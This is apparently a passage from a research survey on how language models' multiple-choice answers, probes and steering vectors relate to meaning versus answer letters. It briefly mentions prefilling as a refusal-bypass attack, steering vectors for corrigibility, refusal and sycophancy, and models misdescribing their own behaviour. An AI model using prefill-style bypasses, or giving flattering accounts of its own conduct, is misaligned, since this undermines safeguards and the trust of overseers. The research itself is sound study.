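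Cappelletti and colleagues also report that prefilled scores often match those from free replies read by a second model. This supports treating the answer token as the model's answer to factual questions, which it would normally answer anyway. Opinion surveys are harder to interpret, because the model might have refused to answer without the prefill. Prefilling originated as an attack that bypasses refusals by starting a compliant reply for the model. A prefilled score on a sensitive question may therefore describe what the model says after someone has started such a reply for it. Researchers who want to measure its ordinary behaviour should also report how often it refuses without the prefill.

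### Asking a question or reading a probability

All the methods so far ask the model a question, but for some properties a researcher can measure the probabilities of ordinary text instead. For example, to test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, the researcher can compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Answering a direct question about which word should come next requires the model to make a judgement about language as well as to have learned the rule.

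Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested linguistic knowledge by comparing the judgements models gave when asked with quantities derived directly from their probabilities. The judgements were generally worse. The two measures also became less consistent as the wording of the prompt moved further from a plain request for the next word. They conclude that failing when asked is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a linguistic generalisation.

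Reading the probability of "A" after a lettered question is not direct measurement in this sense. The probability is exact, but it is the probability of a reply to a question about the text. *My Answer is C* likewise describes first-token scoring as a combination of probability measurement and prompting. The letter score can therefore have the same weaknesses as asking the model a question.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small models on lists of numbers or invented words, with rewards from a judge model that had a hidden preference for one animal, to test whether the trained models acquired that preference. Their main measure was the difference in log-likelihood between two animal names on 40 test items, compared across pairs of runs whose judges favoured different animals. They also considered forced choice, but the sign of the result often reversed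 with the order of the options, which made it unusable for individual pairs of runs.

The effects in this study are small. A transfer score of 0.035, which is typical of its positive results, means that the likelihood ratio of the two names differs by about 7% between the runs. A modest position bias could easily hide that difference, but a bias of equal size in both runs would cancel in the comparison. If the reversals concern the difference between runs, the bias must have differed between them by more than the preference did. Kim and Choi still used forced choice later, alongside open questions, to test whether traits such as rudeness and harshness had transferred.

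The advantage of direct probabilities doesn't extend to every kind of question. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' descriptions of their own behaviour with what they did. Models carried out 86 everyday tasks three times each, and a judge model labelled their behaviour on 23 aspects, such as when an assistant asks the user for clarification. Fourteen models also answered a multiple-choice question about each aspect ten times, with the options reshuffled. On average, a model's most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour on 50.9% of the aspects, compared with 33.3% for random answering. The models generated these answers in full, so a misread first token can't explain the mismatches.

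For four open-weight models, Song and colleagues also used cloze scoring, corrected for length, with the full description of each behaviour as a candidate answer instead of a label. The highest-scoring description matched the most common behaviour on 28.3% of the aspects, compared with 45.7% for the same models' multiple-choice answers. Across whole distributions, however, the likelihoods overlapped more with observed behaviour (0.492, where 1 means identical) than the multiple-choice answers did (0.434). This was partly because the likelihoods, like the behaviour, were spread more evenly over the options. The likelihoods were also sensitive to length, since averaging and summing the log-probabilities selected the same description on only 30.4% of the aspects.

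These results are compatible with Hu and Levy's. In the agreement example, the probability of "are" is the behaviour under study. But the probability of a sentence such as "Asks both before and after the first substantive deliverable" depends on how natural it is as a continuation, which may be unrelated to how often the model asks questions. Removing the labels removes label bias, but researchers still need a reason to think the remaining probability measures the intended property.

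### What a well-formed answer leaves open

Some measurements have none of these format problems. In the clinical study by Liu and colleagues, HIGH and LOW together held at least 0.999 of the probability on average and never less than 0.98, so the remaining probability could change which answer ranked first only in a near tie. The answers were words, so symbol binding played no part. In studies that use letters, counterbalancing removes any additive bias. If coverage is high and answers are stable across encodings, it is reasonable to claim that the answer token stands for the model's answer.

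The claim about concepts needs more evidence than compliance with the format, because a model can comply while its answer depends on the wrong features of the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested this by changing the stated costs of errors. In one comparison, the cost of missing a diabetes case rose from 2 to 20 times the cost of a false alarm, which should raise the log-odds of HIGH. In the mirror-image comparison, the cost of a false alarm rose in the same way, which should lower them. The same arithmetic that separates an answer from a letter preference applies here. Half the difference between the two changes in log-odds measures the response to which error is worse, and half their sum measures the response to larger numbers regardless of what they refer to.

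With the original wording, Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds changed by +0.713 and −0.244. The response to the meaning of the costs was therefore 0.48 and the shared response 0.23. The shared response was the larger of the two in eight of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. Both larger models responded correctly to the original wording but failed under two paraphrases. Coverage stayed high throughout, so checking it would not have revealed these failures. A researcher who tested the larger models with only the original wording would have concluded that they used the costs correctly.

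In the self-descriptions collected by Song and colleagues, the letters may well stand for the models' answers, but those answers often do not match the models' behaviour. When asked how they handle a mistake that a user has pointed out, the models chose "explicitly admit it" in 96.4% of replies, but did so in only 22.9% of the relevant observed cases. Across all aspects, the overlap between the distributions of a model's answers and its behaviour was 0.479, below the 0.581 expected from random answering. The answers also matched other models' behaviour almost as often as the model's own (48.7% against 50.9%). Errors by the judge model, which agreed with the human majority on 83.5% of labels in a check, may account for some mismatches, but the answers are still poor evidence of what the models tend to do.

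Changing the labels had little effect in the fable benchmark, but changing the question exposed the same weakness. Marcuzzo and colleagues asked about each moral separately as true or false, and also tried replacing the correct moral with "None of the other options". The best models contradicted their earlier answers in roughly 20% of cases, depending on the framing. If a single stable judgement about the fable determined the answer, these changes should have made little difference.

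Perfect behaviour would not establish the direction claim, because the toy model can pass every test of label bias while its gradient points mainly along the letter axis. This happens when the letter preference r is zero on every ordinary prompt.

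## Tracing studies: how a model turns a chosen option into a letter

The toy model reduces symbol binding to a single product. In real transformers, researchers have traced symbol binding to particular layers and token positions, mainly with activation patching. This method runs a model on two prompts with different correct answers, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. If replacing a component's state changes the letter, the letter depends on that component. These results also indicate what an answer-token gradient would pick up at each point in the model.

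### Heads that copy a letter

An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, weighting some more than others. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, uses to answer multiple-choice questions. They chose six MMLU topics on which the model did well and calculated how much each component adds directly to the correct letter's logit. Of about 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, 45 supplied 80% of the positive contributions. Patching these 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

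The paper calls some of the 45 heads "correct letter" heads. At the final position, such a head puts most of its attention weight on the letter of the correct option and raises that letter's logit. It locates the letter partly by its place in the list, using information that another head, in layer 24, has moved from the text of the correct option. This explanation is incomplete, because place in the list only partly explained the heads' behaviour when the labels were random letters.

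A model can have some of the relevant knowledge without the machinery for turning an answer into a letter. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 32% on MMLU when Lieberum and colleagues compared the answers' texts, but 26%, close to chance, when they compared the labels. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 65% on texts and 68% on labels. Factors other than size also matter, since Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters answered every colour-copying question correctly in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside models. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that binding appears only at larger sizes in the Chinchilla family because multiple-choice questions are rare in its training data.

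### Position before letter

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) patched the state at the final token of the prompt, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the decisive layer was 24. Copying its state from a prompt whose correct answer was labelled B into one whose correct answer was labelled A switched the model's answer to "B". A single attention head in that layer caused the switch, and later layers raised the chosen letter's logit.

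When the options carried the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's intermediate states first favoured A to D, which were not in the list, and switched to the listed letters at layer 29. Layer 29 also mattered when the researchers patched from a lettered prompt into a numbered one with the correct option in the same position. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 the token at that position.

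Mueller and colleagues tested a similar idea with pairs of prompts that differ in the answers' symbols or order. As Wong and colleagues describe the result, the models seem to compute the correct option's index in the list and then look up the symbol at that index. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, calls this index a positional pointer.

### When the choice becomes readable

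Most of this earlier work intervened at the last token, so it could miss a choice the model made at an earlier token. Wong and colleagues therefore also examined the tokens where each option ends, in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used 100 colour questions like the white-object example and 2,365 school science questions from the ARC-Easy dataset.

Their first probe reads the newline after each option and predicts whether the model will choose that option. It was accurate from the middle layers to the end. Although they trained it only on science questions, it also perfectly separated the right colour from the wrong ones, starting at layer 12 of 28 in Llama and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen.

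A second probe uses a single state after all the options to predict which of the four is the winning option. It succeeded in the middle layers at the newline that ends the list. At the tokens of the answer prefix ("Answer", the colon and the bracket), its accuracy was poor until the late layers, where it rose sharply.

The first option is normally always A, so this probe could be detecting either the chosen option's position or its letter. To distinguish the two, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, left the option texts in place, and applied the same probes without retraining.

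| Where the probe reads | Scored on the winner's new letter | Scored on the winner's position |
|---|---|---|
| End of the options | Fails at every layer | Succeeds in the middle layers |
| Answer prefix | Near-perfect in late layers | Fails in late layers |

They conclude that the model first selects an option and later binds it to a letter. Because the option texts stayed in place in this control, the probe at the end of the options detects the chosen option's position in the list. A state can encode that position without encoding the option's content, such as "white".

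### Whether the model uses what the probes read

Wong and colleagues then patched along the probes' directions. They took a clean prompt and a changed one, in which two options had exchanged letters or texts, and measured how much of the clean answer's logit the patch restored:

faithfulness = (patched logit − changed logit) / (clean logit − changed logit)

A value of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. For the first probe, the researchers copied one number, the state's component along the probe's direction, either between options with the same letter or between options with the same text.

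| What had changed places | Copied between | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | same letter | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Letters | same text | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Texts | same letter | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Texts | same text | −0.28 | 0.00 |

The paper infers that this direction is coupled to the symbol, but most of the pattern would also appear if the direction encoded only whether an option is correct. White is correct in both prompts, so copying its score from one prompt to white in the other changes almost nothing. Copying the score of the option labelled A to the option labelled A in the other prompt marks grey as correct, and the model answers with grey's letter. This reading leaves the −0.28 unexplained. If this reading is right, the experiment is good evidence that a judgement about each option determines the letter, but it does not establish that the judgement contains the letter.

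In contrast, copying the entire state at the newline between options with the same text restored the clean answer completely in Llama (1.02) and mostly in Qwen (0.76) when the letters had changed places. Since the text was the same in both prompts, the state at the end of an option probably also holds the option's letter, in dimensions that the correctness probe does not use.

For the second probe, Wong and colleagues copied the subspace that its four outputs read. The effect was negligible at the end of the options and at the word "Answer", then rose sharply to above 1 at the final bracket. So the probe can read the winner's position at the end of the list, but changing what it reads there does not change the answer. This is expected when only the letters move, because the winner's position is the same in both prompts, but the patch also failed when the texts moved. Later layers may read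 each option's score directly, or use dimensions that the probe missed. Wong and colleagues warn that comparisons between their interventions are uncertain because the interventions differ in dimension. They also note that both models are small and that they used one prompt template and two simple datasets.

### Why a correctness score cannot be the whole mechanism

A score stored at the end of each option can only reflect text the model has already read. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, a LessWrong post, points out that this text is sometimes not enough to judge the option. If the question asks which hand wins at rock-paper-scissors, whether the first option is right depends on the second, which the model has not yet read. If the options come before the question, the model cannot score any of them as it reads them.

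Models can still answer questions when the options come first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 91.8% on ARC-Easy in that order, compared with 98.6% when the question came first. For three combinations of Llama model and task, the post identified the heads that supply 80% of the direct contribution to the correct letter. The lists for the two orders were nearly identical, and the post concludes that a correctness score is not the main mechanism in either order.

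The theoretical argument holds, but the comparison of heads is weaker evidence. Direct contributions identify the components that write the letter, and these could be the same however the model chose the option. The post acknowledges that a circuit based on correctness scores might use the same heads or act through indirect effects. Both sets of results fit a model that scores options early when possible, compares them later if necessary, and uses the same heads to write the letter in either case.

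*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) also found that models compare options late, using the options' texts instead of letters. It scored these texts in 14 models and measured how the hidden states at different token positions vary together. The states become most alike in the middle layers, and useful discrimination between answers appears well after that. Editing one candidate's state around the middle layers could change which candidate the model later preferred, so researchers can study selection without labels.

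### Answer format in a clinical decision

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B choose how urgently a patient needs care, a harder task than copying a colour. Each of 60 patient messages called for one of four recommendations, from monitoring at home (A) to going to the emergency department (D). The models replied either in free text or by letter. For letter replies, the prompt included an added block of 50 to 60 tokens with the options and instructions.

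The models' letter choices mostly followed the recommendations. When the researchers assigned the letters to the recommendations in all 23 other ways, the models kept the same recommendation in 64.5% to 82.6% of cases but the same letter in only 21% to 23%, slightly below chance. A model with a fixed preference would also keep the same recommendation after relabelling, which weakens the result as evidence of clinical judgement. Seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was an acceptable answer for 38 of the 60 patients, so a model that always recommended it would score 63%. Gemma 4B scored lower with the original lettering (55.0%) than with the other 23 (69.8% on average) or in free text (71.7%).

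The researchers examined the models' hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A probe using the features active in the patient's message separated emergencies from other cases with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00, which is evidence that the models encode urgency. The results were similar in the two formats, as the paper stresses. This is expected, because a transformer processes text from left to right and the message comes before the added block, so the hidden states for the message should be practically the same in both.

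At the last token before the reply, the AUC was lower:

| Model | Patient's message, letter format | Last token, letter format | Last token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The drop is about as large in free text, so the lettered format cannot be its main cause. Qwen's autoencoder also reproduces the hidden states with an error of about 34%, and the probe may have missed information that the model still had.

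Fraile Navarro and colleagues calculated each feature's contribution to each letter by multiplying the feature's activity at this token by the dot product of its direction and the letter's unembedding vector. Features that were most active in the added block accounted for 93% of the total in Gemma 4B and 92% in Gemma 12B, when positive and negative contributions were both counted by their size. Three features the study had identified as medical contributed nothing because they were inactive at this token.

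These percentages overstate how far format determines the answer, because they include contributions that raise all four letters equally and so cannot affect which letter the model picks. Features from the added block supplied 77% of the gap between the top two letters in Gemma 12B, and features from the patient's message supplied 23%. Where a feature is most active also does not show what it encodes. A feature that peaks on the words "see a doctor" might be active before the reply because that option suits the patient, and the researchers say they do not yet know what these features encode.

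The calculation also omits later layers, and the paper does not treat it as causal. Interventions on the format features in Gemma 4B changed at most 2 of 60 answers. One of them removed only about 0.4% of the hidden state's length per token, so its failure is weak evidence about whether the features matter.

Requiring a letter can also force a model to commit where it would not in a free reply. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared the two formats in six frontier models. On its emergency cases, judges placed 50.0% of the free-text answers below the emergency level, compared with 20.8% of answers when the models had to respond to the same messages with a letter. Of all 720 free-text replies, 60% made the advice to seek urgent care depend on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading. In such cases the letter does not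 summarise a decision that the model would have expressed in words.

### What a gradient meets along the way

The patching and relabelling results support treating a letter as evidence of which option a model prefers, provided that the model binds letters to options. Changing an option's correctness score changed the letter, and in the triage task the letter usually moved with the recommendation.

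The gradient depends much more on where the researcher takes it. At the answer position in the last layers, the state already holds the letter, so the gradient mostly reflects the difference between the letters' unembedding vectors. In Olmo, a gradient taken at that position between layers 24 and 29 might also include the position of the chosen option. To reach the correctness score, the researcher would have to take the gradient with respect to the states at the ends of the options, and even that score would be the same for "white" and "grey" whenever each is the right answer. The direction for "white" would have to come from earlier in the computation, where the model compares the option with the question.

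A gradient can also nearly vanish along a route that determines the answer. Suppose a letter head gives weight a to "A" and 1 − a to "B", and raises each letter's logit by k times its weight. Its contribution to the logit difference is k(2a − 1). If the weights come from a softmax over two attention scores, and s is the difference between those scores, then the sensitivity to s is

d/ds [k(2a − 1)] = 2k · a(1 − a)

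When a = 0.5, the head contributes nothing to the difference and the sensitivity is 0.5k. When the content of the options has pushed a to 0.99, the head contributes 0.98k, but the sensitivity is only 0.02k, about 4% of its maximum. A bias that adds directly to the letter's logit does not weaken this way. The more confident the model's choice, the more such a bias can dominate the gradient, even if the content alone determined the choice.

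## Re-encoding experiments: whether an intervention follows the meaning or the letter

A vector taken from a late layer at the last token of a prompt may change the answer by acting on a letter that the model has already chosen. Researchers can check for this with a re-encoding test, in which they build the vector under one answer encoding, then keep it fixed and change only the answer encoding of the test questions. As in the white-object example, a vector that carries the concept should favour the concept's new letter, while one that only promotes a letter should still favour the old one.

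### Steering vectors built from lettered answers

The test matters because researchers often build steering vectors from lettered answers and then score them on more lettered answers. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, CAA. It uses pairs of prompts that contain the same question and the same two options. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in slang. One prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, here accepting correction, and the other ends with the opposite letter. The researchers take the difference between the hidden states at the two letters and average it over hundreds of questions. They steer the model by adding this average at every position after the user's prompt.

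Each pair keeps the rest of the prompt constant to isolate the behaviour, but the letter also differs. Let δ be the average difference between the states at "A" and at "B". If "A" is the positive answer in a fraction p of the pairs, the vector contains (2p − 1)δ in addition to anything that represents the behaviour. The letter's contribution cancels at p = 0.5, but a fifth of δ remains at p = 0.6. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the states by letter, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers.

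They scored the vectors on 50 held-out questions in the same format. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. They also asked GPT-4 to rate replies to open-ended questions, which contain no option letters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the corrigibility vector raised the corrigibility rating from 2.82 to 4.70, but the refusal vector left the refusal rating at 4.62.

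Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter was the positive answer so that δ would cancel. They tested 40 datasets on two chat models and measured steerability, the slope of the logit difference between the positive and negative answers against steering strength. The slope still depended on which letter was the positive answer: steering worked better towards "B" in a dataset on corrigibility and towards "A" in one on self-awareness. Correcting for the model's initial preference for a letter does not remove this bias, because the bias is in how much steering changes the preference. In several datasets, steering moved almost half of the items in the wrong direction.

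Different vectors can also have similar scores on lettered questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for 36 behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt, but always tested them with the same format. Vectors from every kind of prompt increased the logit difference on average, and no kind was clearly better than the others. Yet vectors trained on the same items with different prompts had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error doesn't explain this, since vectors from different samples of a few hundred items had similarities above 0.99 when the prompt type stayed the same. Nearly perpendicular vectors can therefore have similar scores, as the theory of non-identifiable vectors predicts.

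### The frozen-vector experiment

Gao and colleagues applied the re-encoding test to vectors built under a single encoding. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels a behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. They paired contexts that share a setting and a behaviour but have different labels. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. Each training prompt described a scenario, listed A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and ended with "Answer:".

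The vector from taboo to expected was the average hidden state at the colon for the expected contexts minus the average for the taboo contexts. Unlike those in the original CAA method, the prompts did not include an answer letter. But the correct answer was always C in one group and always A in the other, so the letter and the meaning were completely confounded. The vectors from taboo to normal and from normal to expected were built in the same way.

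The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers took the vectors from about three quarters of the way through each model and added them, at a strength of 0.8, to the state at the colon of new prompts. No combination of setting and behaviour appeared in both the training and the test data. The researchers fixed the vectors, layers and strength before changing any answer encodings.

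Now suppose a new prompt defines A as expected, B as taboo and C as normal, so that C no longer means "expected". It also lists the options in the order C, A, B. Let Δ(A) be the change that steering causes in the log-probability of "A". For the vector from taboo to expected, the three effects are:

| Effect | What it follows | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic-label effect | The letters that now mean "expected" and "taboo" | Δ(A) − Δ(B) |
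| Extraction-index effect | The letters that had these meanings when the vector was built | Δ(C) − Δ(A) |
| Extraction-row effect | The letters now in the third and first rows, where these answers used to stand | Δ(B) − Δ(C) |

These are the meaning, letter and row effects. The main experiment left the letters in their usual rows and changed only what they stood for. The figures below are averages over the models and the three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

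| Meanings of A / B / C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal (cyclic) | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo (cyclic) | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected (swap) | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal (swap) | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo (swap) | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The meaning effect and the letter effect are the same quantity under the original encoding, but the letter effect is larger under all five remappings. Under the two cyclic remappings, adding an answer's vector slightly reduces the model's preference for that answer over the one the vector was built to steer away from.

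The vector may still contain something about the concept, even though these figures are negative. Under a cyclic remapping, a vector that only pushed "C" up and "A" down by equal amounts would have a meaning effect of minus half its letter effect, or about −1.5 here, and the measured values are less negative than that. We can estimate how much letter and meaning each contribute by averaging over all six mappings. Each meaning then has each letter equally often, so a vector that pushes only on letters has an average meaning effect of zero, and vice versa. The averages in the table are 3.60 for the letter and 1.02 for the meaning, which add up to about the original 4.63. By this estimate, a little over a fifth of the original gain follows the meaning.

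The swap that gives 2.18 leaves taboo assigned to the letter A. Two of the three vectors steer away from taboo, and a vector that mainly suppressed "A" would still make the taboo answer less likely under this mapping. Part of the 2.18 may therefore come from the letter.

### Letter, row or a more general label

Each letter always appeared in the same row, so the letter effect in this table could be a preference for a position in the list. Gao and colleagues separated the effects of letter and position by combining the six mappings with all six row orders and three sets of labels: A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3. They matched the sets by order, so "Z" and "3" corresponded to "C". This gave 108 conditions for each vector, and the results below are averages over the conditions in which a model passed a test of whether it understood the labels.

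| Model | Meaning effect | Letter effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The letter effect exceeds the row effect in every model. It also exceeds the meaning effect in all except Qwen.

When Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 309 pairs that models classified correctly under all six mappings, the letter effect, averaged over models, was still larger than the meaning effect (1.46 against about 1.03). This addresses the possibility that the models did not understand the task well enough for the meaning to matter, since without steering they classified only 47% to 51% of the contexts correctly on average, where chance is 33%.

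The effect is partly specific to the tokens "A", "B" and "C". In Gemma, for example, it fell from 3.36 with A/B/C to 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with 1/2/3. The remaining effect raises the scores of labels that the researchers did not use to build the vector. It might come from a representation of label order, or from similarities between the unembedding vectors of matching labels. Gao and colleagues caution that the result shows how steering changes scores and is not evidence that the models represent an abstract index.

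### The measured gradient subspace

To find the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect, the researchers computed answer-token gradients, which are the gradients of the three logit differences between "A", "B" and "C" with respect to the hidden state at the colon. They computed these for each training prompt, scaled each gradient to length one, and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. They then used a singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions along which the gradients were most concentrated. They kept the fewest directions (out of 2, 4, 8 or 16) that captured at least 90% of the gradients' squared length on separate validation prompts, which was 4 in Llama, 8 in Mistral and Gemma, and 16 in Qwen.

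If the columns of U are these directions, the steering vector v splits into two perpendicular parts:

v = UUᵀv + (v − UUᵀv)

The part inside the subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of its letter effect. The rest kept 1.0% of the effect, and stretching it to the length of the whole vector made almost no difference.

The 96.3% is less surprising than it seems, because steps perpendicular to the gradients have no first-order effect on the logit differences. The result confirms that the gradients are similar across prompts and that the approximation works well at this strength. The 15.4% is more informative, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional state would have, on average, at most 16/4,096 (0.4%) of its squared length in such a subspace.

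The vector also aligns with particular letters within the subspace. Random vectors of the same length, drawn from the subspace in proportion to the natural variation of the hidden states, shifted the answer probabilities almost as much overall, but their letter effect was only 0.009, compared with 0.207 for the relevant part of the steering vector. These two figures and those for the gradient, position and depth tests are based on differences in probability rather than log-probability.

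The inactive 84.6% may still encode the social norm. Every answer in this test is a letter, whichever mapping the prompt uses, so the test can detect a meaning effect only as a change in letter logits. A component chosen to have little influence on those logits can't produce such an effect.

### Steering with the gradient itself

Gao and colleagues tested the direction claim most directly by steering with the answer-token gradient, averaged over training prompts and scaled to the same length as the CAA vector. They ran it through the same five remappings. Its letter effect was 0.417, nearly twice the CAA vector's 0.215. The letter effect exceeded the meaning effect by 0.526, which implies a meaning effect of about −0.11.

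This is close to the result expected from a vector that affects only letters. Such a vector's meaning effects sum to zero over the six mappings. Its meaning effect equals its letter effect under the original mapping, so its meaning effects under the other five must average minus one fifth of that value, or about −0.08. The answer-token gradient at this layer therefore behaves like a direction for letters and shows no sign of the norm that the questions were about.

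The difference between the letters' unembedding vectors, which requires no prompts, also followed the letter more than the meaning, with a letter effect of 0.152. The gradient had a cosine of only 0.33 with the whole CAA vector but 0.85 with the part inside the subspace. This test covers only the final token at about 75% depth, where earlier tracing studies suggest the letter may already be present.

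### Earlier layers and earlier tokens

Vectors from earlier layers gave a different result. The researchers repeated the remappings with vectors from four depths, all scaled to the length of the vector at 75% depth. At 50% depth, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect by 0.061. The letter effect was larger by 0.098 at 62.5%, 0.236 at 75% and 0.208 at 87.5%. In Llama and Mistral the letter effect was already larger by 62.5%, while in Qwen and Gemma it became larger at a later depth. This agrees with the tracing evidence that models choose an option before they bind it to a letter.

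Taking the vector from the end of the scenario, before the question and options, reduced the letter effect by 98.3%, from 0.218 to 0.004. This drop was expected, because at that token the model has not yet read which letter stands for which answer. The meaning effect was also close to zero, at 0.007. The state at the end of the scenario may contain information about the norm, but adding the vector before the answer did not make the model use it.

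### Cases in which the meaning effect is larger

The letter effect was larger in some experiments, but not on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions that the models had to label as bad, ok or good. There, the meaning effect averaged over the four models was larger under all five remappings. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.20, while the letter effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.10.

The dataset may not be the reason. For Social Chemistry, Gao and colleagues used middle layers in three of the four models: layer 16 instead of 23 in Llama and Mistral, and layer 20 instead of 31 in Gemma. Interventions on NormBank also follow the meaning at about this depth. They kept the same layer only for Qwen, where interventions tend to follow the meaning anyway. They also used a higher intervention strength, and the pairs compared different actions instead of one behaviour in two contexts, so the vectors may have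 captured a broader contrast between good and bad. Running Social Chemistry at 75% depth would separate the effect of the dataset from that of the layer.

In MNLI, the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The average letter effect was larger than the average meaning effect under all five remappings. The letter effect was larger in Gemma, Mistral and Llama, by 3.09, 2.65 and 1.27 respectively, but in Qwen the meaning effect was larger by 1.97. Depth cannot explain why MNLI is an exception, because the experiment used the later layers.

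Task accuracy does not seem to explain Qwen's reversal. Without steering, Qwen classified 61% to 83% of the MNLI items correctly, depending on the mapping, which was better than Llama or Mistral. But Gemma scored 64% to 67% and had the largest advantage for the letter. Qwen may instead bind its answer to a letter later, so that the tested layer still holds a less processed choice. Its large row effect on NormBank fits this idea, because a model that has selected an option but not yet its letter could represent the option's place in the list. However, Gemma also switched from meaning to letters later than Llama and Mistral on NormBank, and it did not reverse on MNLI.

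The letter effect persisted with a different method, inference-time intervention, which uses probes to choose attention heads and then adds vectors to their outputs. On NormBank, letter effects under the remappings ranged from 6.26 to 7.34, and meaning effects ranged from −3.05 to 1.71. These figures exclude Llama because the method did not improve its score even under the original encoding, although the best probe had an accuracy of 0.785.

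Four models are enough to refute the assumption that a gain under one encoding demonstrates control over a concept, but too few to estimate how often the assumption fails. The narrow confidence intervals describe variation among test items, not among models, and the average MNLI result depends heavily on Gemma. Without Gemma, the letter effect is larger in only three of the five remappings. The researchers ran all four models without their usual chat formatting. All four are instruction-tuned and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger models or to base models.

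### Building the vector from several encodings

If the problem is that each letter always goes with the same meaning, varying the pairing while building the vector should help. Gao and colleagues built a vector for the same contrast under each of the six mappings, averaged the six vectors, and rescaled the result to the original length. The letters' contributions largely cancel, as they do in the toy model when each gradient is multiplied by the label mapping before averaging.

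| Model | Letter minus meaning, original vector | Letter minus meaning, balanced vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |

The balanced vector favours meaning in every model except Mistral, where the letter has a small advantage. Its gain under the original encoding is much smaller than the other vector's, 1.26 compared with 4.62, so a researcher who judged vectors only by this score would choose the worse one. When the model has to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the balanced vector has the larger effect, 3.91 compared with 2.85.

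The researchers built another vector from short prompts that named a label but described no scenario, and it raised the target word's score by 2.62. Promoting the word "expected" therefore does not require a judgement about what is expected, so an intervention that works with words may still not follow the meaning.

The CAA vectors that Panickssery and colleagues published do much better in a re-encoding test than Gao's single-mapping vectors. When A and B were swapped, the hallucination and refusal vectors kept 94% to 110% of their effect on the intended answer. If we split these effects as before, the letter accounts for at most about 5% of the original effect in either direction. The mix of letters in the training questions could explain this, as could the earlier layer the vectors came from.

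### Steering in free text

A vector can pass the letter test without changing what the model writes. Gao and colleagues applied the published vectors to two Llama 2 chat models and collected 918 free replies. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 10 for the relevant behaviour, and the researchers used the median score. On 180 replies that people also scored, the correlation with the human scores was 0.93.

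| Behaviour | 13B, lettered questions | 13B, free replies | 7B, lettered questions | 7B, free replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3.81 | 2.72 | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| Refusal | 3.76 | 0.10 | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | −0.66 | 0.49 | −0.29 | 1.74 |

The columns for lettered questions show changes in the log-probability difference, and those for free replies show changes in the rating, so only their signs and reliability are comparable. The refusal vector strongly affected lettered questions in both models, even after the letters were swapped, but had no reliable effect on free replies. The sycophancy vector did not increase the score on lettered questions but clearly increased sycophancy in the 7B model's free replies. Hallucination in free replies clearly increased only in the larger model.

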